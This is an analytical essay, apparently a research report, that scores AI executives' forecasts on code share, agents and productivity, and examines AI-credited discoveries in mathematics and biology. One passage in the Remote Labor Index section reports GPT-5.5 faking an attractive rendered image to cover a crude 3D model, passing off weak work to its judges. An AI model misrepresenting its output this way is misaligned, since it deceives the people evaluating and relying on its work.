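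A two-to-one ratio in the sceptic's favour is weak evidence, so it would be unreasonable to dismiss everything Amodei says about AI because of this forecast, or to have believed everything he said if it had come true. Log scores add up across forecasts, so ten independent misses like this one would favour the sceptic by about 2,000 to one. This is why records of many forecasts are much more informative than a single one. The result also depends on taking Amodei's confidence to be 65 percent. If he had really been 90 percent sure, he would have lost to the sceptic by 2.9 bits.

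### The figures since then

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. A straight line between those two points passes through roughly 45 percent in October 2025, so Greenblatt's estimate of about half looks sound.

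According to a footnote, Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90 percent or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. The footnote adds that the 80 percent is conservative, because the company can't trace all of Claude's work and because some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. If such tools produced a tenth of all the lines, Claude's share of the rest would be at least 80 ÷ 90, or 89 percent. The forecast may therefore have come true for merged code at Anthropic around the middle of 2026, and it had quite likely done so by December.

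The press still reported the figure inconsistently. The Decoder put "over 90%" in its headline about the document, while The Next Web used the measured figure in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A widely shared post claimed that 80% of Anthropic's engineers had "moved to agents". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* traced that claim to the same statistic about code.

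The public evidence for other frontier developers is mostly individual testimony. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, hadn't written any code for more than two months. Engineers at OpenAI have said much the same about their own work. However, a tool's keenest users aren't typical of their company, and Cherny is also responsible for selling Claude Code. Google's Pichai gave a company-wide figure of more than 25 percent in October 2024, but that is too old to describe Google now.

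Estimates for the whole industry conflict. Kahn put AI's share at 20 to 40 percent in most businesses outside Anthropic in January 2026. Two months later, Daring Fireball guessed that AI was generating 90 percent or more of all new lines. Figures that Anthropic cites from GitHub, where most of the world's programmers store their work, give that guess some support. GitHub received about a billion commits (saved changes to code) in all of 2025, and by mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, or some 14 billion a year. If people still made a billion a year and AI accounted for the increase, people would be making only about 7 percent of commits. This estimate is rough, since commits vary widely in size and some of the increase may come from newcomers or older kinds of automation. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, cited a much lower figure in February, when Claude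 Code accounted for about 4 percent of GitHub commits. That figure covers only one tool and predates most of the growth.

Both estimates could be roughly right. A bank's programmers may still write most of its code while agents elsewhere produce enormous numbers of small apps. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with some coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. So by December 2026, AI may write 90% of the world's new code by volume, though probably still not 90% of the code at an ordinary company.

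### Why the share is a poor guide to productivity

If AI writes 90 percent of the code, that would mean programmers are ten times as productive only if they were producing the same useful code as before with a tenth of the labour. Anthropic's engineers are instead producing far more code, with the typical engineer merging eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Even if Claude had replaced every line that people used to write, that would account for only an eighth of the new total, and the rest is additional. Daring Fireball made the same argument about the industry, where AI is being used for programs that nobody would otherwise have written.

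Some of this extra code is valuable and some is hardly worth having. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has seen colleagues generate a diagram of every dependency in a project, and redo a project's entire statistical method for the sake of one check. Kwa (2026) tried to convert the eightfold increase into a gain in research. The simplest version of his model assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has done nothing for the other half, such as thinking and writing. Output then rises by the square root of the increase in code:

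8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

AI also tends to write more lines of code for the same task. If Claude's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, which Kwa calls a sketchy estimate, the real increase in output is about 4.4-fold and the productivity gain falls to about twofold. His overall guess is a 2.5-fold gain. Progress at a laboratory also depends on computing power for experiments, so he estimates that making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up overall progress by only about 1.8 times. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Nine months earlier, Greenblatt had guessed that even if AI wrote 90 percent of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive.

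Experiments should settle this better than models can, and METR has run the best-known ones. In the first half of 2025, it recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the programmers believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. A company whose programmers were in that position could have reported great enthusiasm and a rising share of AI-written code while its work slowed down.

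People still quote the 19 percent figure, but it describes tools from early 2025. METR began a larger trial that August with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first study. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust its results. The returning programmers finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI and the new recruits 4 percent faster, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. Many programmers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore lost the people and tasks that AI helped most, so the true gain was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruiting harder.

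METR has since tried other methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 (METR, 2026). The median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who know how badly the programmers in the first trial misjudged themselves, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided the problem of missing tasks by giving everyone the same task of making a training script run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is a speed-up of 1.8 times between two models, and it doesn't show how either compares with using no AI.

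Epoch AI, a research group, has a more promising measure than counting lines of code. It asks AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged change without AI. Epoch AI applied this measure to 7,524 changes in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and found a small but growing fraction of days on which a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work.

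Faster coding also leaves other delays in place. Anthropic found that its engineers couldn't review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* notes that DORA, a research programme on how companies deliver software, links AI use to both more frequent releases and more instability.

The best evidence on Anthropic as a whole comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. In informal polls, staff had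 said that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public wording was defensible but a mild case of underhype. The speedup matters more than the share of code written by AI, which Amodei had overstated and which is easy to grasp but not very informative.

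### The case for Amodei

Amodei's March 2025 forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code within six months was hype, because it went well beyond the evidence and the outcome didn't support it. Claude was writing a few percent of Anthropic's merged code when he spoke. But he was right about the direction at a time when other executives expected much less. That same week Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, said that AI might write 20 to 30 percent of code, "not 90%". Krishna's estimate was closer for most companies in September 2025, but Amodei's would have been a better guide to the end of 2026.

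His defenders can also say that he was only a little late. AI's share of merged code at Anthropic probably took 14 months or somewhat more to reach 90 percent, which is at least eight months past his outer limit. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". Whether eight months is a short delay depends on how much larger his errors would be on longer forecasts. If his forecasts tend to run less than a year late, his five-year warning about jobs is hardly affected, but if they tend to take more than twice as long as he says, five years becomes more than ten. One forecast isn't enough to tell which description is better.

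Greenblatt worried that his criticism would teach executives to stop making specific predictions, and he promised to praise those who made them. He has a point, because Amodei's forecast was specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike Altman's statement putting superintelligence "a few thousand days" away. Mocking Amodei for his forecast will encourage more vague predictions like Altman's.

This defence justifies the forecast much better than what he said afterwards, and Amodei's reluctance to admit the miss troubled Greenblatt more than the miss itself. If Greenblatt's estimate is right, Amodei could have told Benioff that Claude was writing about half of Anthropic's merged code, up from a few percent in February. That would have been impressive, and he would have lost about one bit by admitting that he had been too early.

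## Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

In early January 2025, two months before Amodei's forecast about code, Sam Altman made a broader and much more hedged forecast about work. He wrote in *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog, that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might "materially change the output of companies" (Altman, 2025). Altman named a year, but the "may" makes his forecast compatible with any outcome, and he did not specify how many companies would change or how big a change would be material. In the previous sentence he wrote more boldly that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", so a reader could easily have taken the "may" for modesty.

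An AI agent takes a goal, plans the steps, carries them out in a web browser or other software, checks the result and decides what to do next, whereas a chatbot gives an answer and leaves the user to act on it. The consultancy McKinsey defines agents as systems capable of "autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has defined them more loosely as "AI that can go out and do work independently for you". Her definition covers a program that orders groceries, though few people would say that such a program had joined the workforce.

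### How "may" became "the year of agents"

Journalists dropped Altman's hedge almost immediately. VentureBeat (2025) quoted his sentence correctly, but under a subheading that said agents "will join the workforce this year". NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) made the same change in its opening sentence.

Altman's colleagues also stopped hedging the forecast. At Davos on 21 January, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said he thought 2025 was the year ChatGPT would go from being "this super smart thing" that answers questions to "doing things in the real world for you", according to Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025). Seven weeks later, at a conference in Las Vegas, he repeated the prediction without the "I think". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Product Chief Says ChatGPT Will Become Agentic in 2025* (2025) reported him saying that this was the year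 ChatGPT would go from answering questions to "doing things for you in the real world".

Friar was just as definite, saying "2025 is the year of agents" in remarks that TelecomTalk published. She added that OpenAI had started talking about it in the second half of 2024 and that the whole industry now used the term. She also said OpenAI was not "selling ahead", meaning that it already had products to show. The two executives gave much the same message, and one of them used nearly identical words on two occasions. This is better evidence of a talking point than anything in Amodei's warning about jobs.

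OpenAI's message became more certain, but also more modest. Weil's examples included filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms, which would be useful to a customer but would hardly change a company's output. OpenAI could keep Weil's promise by releasing a product that did a few errands, which it did within days, but fulfilling Altman's forecast would take much more.

### Cutting expectations a hundredfold

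On 20 January 2025, the day before Weil spoke at Davos, Altman responded to a rumour on X that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI (Fortune, 2025). He wrote that "twitter hype is out of control again" and that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month. He ended the post by promising "some very cool stuff" and asking followers to "pls chill and cut your expectations 100x!" (Windows Central, 2025). The day before Altman's post, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had complained of "vague AI hype" on social media, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025).

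Altman's advice to cut expectations a hundredfold was good, though the number can only mean "a lot". On 23 January OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, as a "research preview". Axios' *AI+* (2025) noted that the demonstrations offered only slightly easier ways to buy concert tickets and order groceries. The reporter who tried it for Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* found it slower, more frustrating and more expensive than doing the tasks in person. Altman's post was therefore not underhype, at least about that month's product.

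The January forecast and the January warning are compatible, because the forecast is about a whole category of products over a year and the warning is about the next few weeks at one company. A company also has different incentives when making each kind of statement. Customers can try a new release within hours, and almost anything will disappoint them if they expect AGI, so a company benefits from lowering expectations just before a launch. No single bad product can refute a forecast about agents in general, and investors who are buying a share of future profits care more about the category than about this month's release. Altman may have believed both statements, but his announcement that OpenAI knew how to build AGI had probably encouraged the rumours he was complaining about.

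### How well agents do freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) is a good test of whether agents were able to join the workforce. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI published it in October 2025. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, including architectural drawings, animated videos, product designs and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some had taken more than 100 hours.

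An agent gets the client's written brief and input files and has to produce the finished work without help. Three people then compare the result with the freelancer's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. The judges agreed about 94 percent of the time, probably in part because nearly all the work was clearly bad. One common fault was a video far shorter than the client had asked for, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

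In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced passing work on six of the projects, or 2.5 percent. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, launched that July, did so on about three. Clients had paid freelancers a total of $520 for those three, out of nearly $144,000 for the whole set.

| Results published | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | 1.3% |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
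| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 41.3% |

The mid-2026 results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November results from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

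Some of that rise came from better elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. By mid-2026 the testers were giving each model up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs and, where a task needed it, a powerful graphics chip. They also added a second agent that criticised the first agent's work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. These changes can't explain the whole increase. GPT-5.5 scored less than half as much as Fable 5 with a similar set-up, though it had a smaller budget. In Anthropic's own comparison, Fable 5.2 scored more than double the 17.9 percent of its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

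People still have to judge agents' work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9 percent, almost three times the rate from human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. To catch that, a judge has to open the 3D file, which an AI judge that can't operate the software well won't do. An employer who hands work to an agent likewise needs someone who can open the files and check them.

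Failed projects also add to the cost of using an agent. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full amount every time, a 15.8 percent success rate would have put the cost of each acceptable project at about $950, more than the $633 freelancers charged on average. At a 41.3 percent success rate, the cost would fall to about $360. Actual costs were lower because most projects didn't reach the limit, but the calculation shows why an agent can improve a great deal before it is worth hiring.

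The index is in some ways a harsh test of Altman's forecast. It requires agents to finish without supervision, although new employees get plenty of correction. It also leaves out back-end programming, which judges can't easily inspect in a browser, even though programming was what agents did best in 2025. The index is more lenient in excluding work that involves talking to clients or colleagues, which most jobs require.

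### Whether companies' output changed

A capable agent changes a company's output only if the company uses it, so testing the second half of the forecast also requires evidence of adoption. In the summer of 2025, McKinsey found that 88 percent of organisations used AI in at least one part of the business, but nearly two-thirds were still experimenting or running pilots (Mitchell, 2025, *McKinsey report shows AI interest but slow scaling*).

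McKinsey ran its survey again in May and June 2026, with 1,719 respondents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37 percent said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. Only about 6 percent credited AI with at least 5 percent of operating profit and called its effect significant, also unchanged from 2025. Yet 80 percent said AI had made them personally more productive.

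Among organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, the share expanding agents beyond pilots in some part of the business rose from 27 to 40 percent, while among smaller ones it stayed at 22 percent. Altman's defenders could point out that roughly a quarter of companies were already putting agents to work in mid-2025. However, respondents decided for themselves what fitted McKinsey's definition of an agent, and by then software sellers were using the term for many kinds of products.

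The flat 37 percent is weaker evidence against Altman's forecast than it looks. Altman wrote about output, and a company can produce more without earning more if competition forces it to cut prices or if AI is expensive. A fifth of respondents said running costs had limited their use of AI. The question also covered every kind of AI, not just agents, and respondents gave impressions rather than measurements. METR's first trial with programmers showed that such impressions can be badly wrong.

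Other answers in the survey show signs of real change. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisations had decided not to buy some piece of software because they could build it themselves with coding agents. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) found that job postings grew more slowly at firms more exposed to agents. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, describes shifting demand for freelancers and larger budgets for projects that involve AI. These findings don't establish that agents materially changed the output of companies in general, but by late 2026 it would be just as hard to claim that agents had no effect.

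### What OpenAI has said since

Altman announced success as early as June 2025. In an essay called "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that the year "has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work", and gave computer code as the example. He didn't return to his forecast about the output of companies. In its review of 2025 for software developers, OpenAI similarly called tools for building agents the year's "big shift" and praised the progress of Codex, its coding agent.

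The company's account was more modest for everyone else. *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, by Simo, the head of OpenAI's applications business, set out plans to turn ChatGPT from "a reactive chatbot" into something that helps people get things done. Weil had promised the same change for 2025. Simo wrote that OpenAI had begun it that year and would now "double down", which comes close to admitting that the change was taking longer than promised.

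Outsiders were blunter about the forecast. In *What Went Wrong With OpenAI’s Year of Agents?*, Palazzolo and Muppidi judged that Altman, like many other AI leaders, had been "overly optimistic". In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport described ChatGPT agent spending 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu, and concluded that nobody knew how to build the promised digital employees. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, spoke of "overpredictions" and preferred to call this the "Decade of the Agent".

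Newport was right about 2025 but too confident about what would follow. He quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who argued that language models could never deliver on such promises. Ten months later, a language model was completing two-fifths of a varied set of freelance projects.

### Scoring a forecast that says "may"

The most generous reading of Altman's sentence is that a few agents would start doing real work and change a few companies. Coding agents had probably met that standard by the end of 2025, since Claude was by then writing about half the code Anthropic merged. But an AI company using its own coding tool is an unusual employer, and "join the workforce" suggests a much wider range of jobs.

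If the forecast meant that agents could do a substantial share of ordinary office work by themselves, it was false in 2025, when the best agent failed 97 percent of the freelance projects. By November 2026 it had become roughly true as a claim about capability, although a client would still have to reject more than half of Fable 5.2's work. The claim about companies' output remains unsettled.

Taken literally, however, the sentence can't be wrong, and Altman might have meant a probability of 20 percent or 80 percent. On the log score that Greenblatt applied to Amodei, the failed forecast would have earned Altman about −0.3 at 20 percent and −2.3 at 80 percent. It would be unfair to call such a hedged sentence hype by itself. OpenAI's unhedged message that 2025 was "the year of agents" was hype about office work in general but a fair description of programming.

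Altman could have made the forecast testable without knowing any more than he did, by writing, "There is a 70 percent chance that by 31 December 2025 an agent on public sale will complete a fifth of a fixed set of freelance projects, unaided, to a standard that clients accept." The Remote Labor Index didn't exist yet, but OpenAI could have paid someone to assemble such a set. Agents would have fallen far short of that threshold in 2025 and reached it by November 2026, which is much more informative than arguing about the word "may". He could also have made a testable forecast about company output by predicting that 10 percent of the companies in McKinsey's next survey would credit AI with a significant effect and at least 5 percent of their operating profit; the actual share was 6 percent.

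Altman may have drawn less criticism because his forecast was vague. The LessWrong forum user jessicata, who scores AI predictions every year, marked Amodei's coding forecast false and did not include Altman's forecast about agents, though the list is only a convenience sample.

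## Announced discoveries in mathematics and biology

Altman's forecast about agents was compatible with almost any outcome. When a company announces that its AI has discovered something, there is a result to examine, so the claim should be easier to check. But these announcements usually make four claims at once, and any of them can be false while the others are true:

- The result is correct.
- The result is new.
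- The model did most of the work.
- The announcement gives fair credit to the people whose ideas the result depends on.

Specialists can check whether a result is correct, and in mathematics a computer often can too. Checking whether it is new means searching the literature, and the answer is always provisional because nobody has read everything. How the work was divided between staff and the model is the hardest to check from outside, because only the company has the logs showing what staff told the model, how often they ran it and which failures they discarded. Fair credit depends partly on who knew what and partly on the customs of the field.

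### Ten problems that people had already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. Another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, lists them online and marks which are still open. In October 2025 OpenAI staff were running GPT-5 on the list, and their description of the results grew stronger as it passed from one person to the next.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) describes three successive statements about GPT-5 and Erdős problems. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, first called the model "superhuman at literature search" and joked that it had "solved" problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had dealt with ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, who by then led OpenAI's science work, announced that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős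 problems". His wording presented problems that one website listed as open as problems that nobody had solved.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) explains that "open" on the site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a paper with the solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Demis Hassabis replied to OpenAI's post, "This is embarrassing." Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, wrote that OpenAI's staff had been "hoisted by their own GPTards". Hassabis and LeCun worked for competitors and probably enjoyed the episode, but Bloom had no rival product to promote, and he praised the model's literature searches as useful and impressive.

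Weil's post disappeared and OpenAI staff apologised. Bubeck acknowledged that "only solutions in the literature were found", according to TechCrunch (2025), and added that searching the literature is hard. GPT-5 had searched the literature and located correct solutions, but they weren't new, and the credit belonged to the people who had published them. The Decoder pointed out that Bubeck had used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" while knowing what the model had really done. Weil's claim that the problems were "previously unsolved" was false. Carelessness seems likelier than deceit, because the man who ran the list of problems was bound to notice the error.

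### The unit distance conjecture

Models soon solved some problems that really were open, though not reliably. A January 2026 TechCrunch article, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*, described a ChatGPT proof that went further than a related 2013 argument by the Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies. Soon afterwards a group of mathematicians called First Proof tried AI models on ten research problems. Scientific American reported that the models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct, and one of those was nearly identical to an existing proof.

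On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a much more important result. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a plane, and he came to believe that this number could grow only slightly faster than *n*. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this conjecture by finding arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014. At that value, the guaranteed number of pairs per point rises by about 10 percent for every thousandfold increase in points, whereas Erdős expected growth to fall eventually below any such fixed rate.

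Nine outside mathematicians, including Alon, Bloom and Sawin, checked the proof and explained it in a companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. Nobody doubts that the proof is correct. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI had asked to check the number theory, was quickly convinced. Erdős had built his best arrangement from a square grid, whose points behave like a simple extension of the whole numbers. The model used more complicated number systems and let their complexity grow without limit.

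The answer was new, but it relied on many existing ideas. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, complained that the AI's paper did not properly cite closely related work. If a human had left out those citations, she wrote, readers would assume the author hadn't known about the earlier work. But a model is in some sense familiar with all of it. Victor Wang asked whether the mathematicians whose papers the model had probably used had expected an AI company to make headlines with them.

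OpenAI wrote that AI had solved the problem "autonomously", and the companion paper supports this. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used Codex to improve the explanation. But OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and didn't say in the announcement how many of the others it failed to solve. Wood warned that a published success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI later measured how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of computing power, which partly answers her objection.

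The mathematicians disagreed more about how impressive the result was. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, at first misunderstood Bubeck and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening adjusting his view of the world, then learned the next morning that the model had disproved it, which was "a big relief". He thought a proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things.

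Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. He guessed that a few hints would get an expert much of the way to this one, starting with "look for a counterexample" and "take the best known construction and generalize it". Wood thought that the same experts could have found the counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier, though nobody had a reason to do so. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly tried and failed to disprove the conjecture, warned that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. Gowers would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, without hesitation.

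OpenAI chose favourable quotations for its announcement, but the announcement wasn't hype. The main text quotes two passages from Bloom's remarks and omits the two paragraphs between them. In one, Bloom predicted that some specialists would be disappointed by how little the result reveals about geometry. In the other, he stressed that people had significantly improved the proof. But Gowers, who had no need to flatter OpenAI, also called the problem the first famous open problem in his field that AI had solved without human intervention.

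### Navier–Stokes and the argument over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. Mathematicians had long wondered whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that they do if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof solves one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. It has no immediate practical use, because real fluids consist of molecules and can't move infinitely fast.

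A computer had checked every step in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original question, but that is far easier than checking the whole proof.

About 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. On a call with reporters, executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) discloses how staff guided the work. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When some agents solved a similar problem for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes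 and gave them that solution. They also used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. Staff acted much as a good research supervisor does, and the model still did most of the mathematics.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working privately on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. By 22 August they had a computer-checked proof that a fluid governed by the Euler equations can reach infinite speed under a smooth force. Rumours that exaggerated what they had solved reached OpenAI, which started its own effort on 1 September. Buckmaster spoke to Bubeck on 6 September.

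In a public statement, Buckmaster wrote that he was first told the model had simply been given the problem. Alpöge had heard from Bubeck that there was "very little human input". During the calls, it emerged that a whole team had worked on the problem, starting the model on easier ones and using what Buckmaster called an "insane amount of compute". Buckmaster also wrote that he was offered sole authorship of a paper presenting the Navier–Stokes result, and that Bubeck wanted Alpöge left out. He says that when he threatened to go public, the reply was, "Why would you ruin your career?" Forkast reported that Bubeck has called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

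The two mathematicians had put all their drafts into Codex, so Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on them. He said OpenAI did not answer that question. OpenAI later wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it became public. It added that de-identified data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. In a firmer statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI called it impossible for Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" to have influenced the system. Both statements could be true, because the collaboration had lasted about a year and the firmer statement covers only those two months, which include the August breakthrough.

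Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI, like him, had used an outside force, which Live Science reports almost nobody else was doing. He does not accuse OpenAI of using his data. The official problem includes versions with an outside force, and OpenAI says it tried every version. Its agents could search a stored copy of the internet, which probably included the published papers that Buckmaster and Alpöge had built on. Unlike Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof for the Euler equations, OpenAI's needed no outside force.

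Even if no data leaked, the rumours probably helped OpenAI. Learning that a famous problem may have a solution within reach is, in Gowers' terms, a valuable hint, and OpenAI acknowledges that the rumours prompted its effort.

Two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, have a stronger claim to credit than the public argument suggests. They had spent several years developing a way to make such equations break down, but the outside force they used wasn't smooth enough to meet the prize's conditions. According to Quanta Magazine, both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on their work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the pair the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. OpenAI recognised Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority on the Euler equations with an outside force, and said it didn't intend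 to claim the prize. It didn't mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa in the main text of its announcement.

### Anthropic's CRISPR-like system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an enzyme system with possible parallels to CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool. TIC's en la Web's *Anthropic descubre enzimas con Claude* (2026) reports that about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, identified more than 200,000 candidate genes and narrowed them down to 20 for closer study. Amodei cited the find at the UN Security Council as evidence that AI can speed up science. Two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic was still working in its laboratory to find out what the system does, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026).

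Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, had already studied the system for four years. *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026) reported that his team often used Claude and had given it important findings. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported that Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. He didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

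Anthropic said that it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from the *New York Times*. If true, this answers the suspicion of copying, but not Mestre's point about human guidance. Independent discovery is quite plausible, because two groups searching similar databases may notice the same pattern. It would also be good evidence that the pattern is real. But nobody can yet tell whether the system works like CRISPR, so the comparison is premature.

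Biology has no equivalent of Lean, but a company can ask an independent laboratory to test its results. In August 2026 Anthropic published a better-supported claim, about proteins that Claude had designed to attach to 15 targets. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs and found successful ones for 14 of the targets (Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*). Adaptyv Bio judged Claude at least as good as an expert at operating protein design tools, but answered "Well no, not yet" to its own question of whether AI could now solve all diseases.

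### Promises to cure disease

Executives have promised much broader advances than proteins that bind to a target. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) collects several examples. Hassabis expects a "golden era for scientific discovery" within ten years. Altman has predicted that AI will help fix the climate and discover all of physics. Amodei expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine to take five to ten, although in *Machines of Loving Grace* he counts those years from the arrival of powerful AI. At a conference covered in SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026), Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences work, discussed the company's aim of making the entire research and development process ten times faster.

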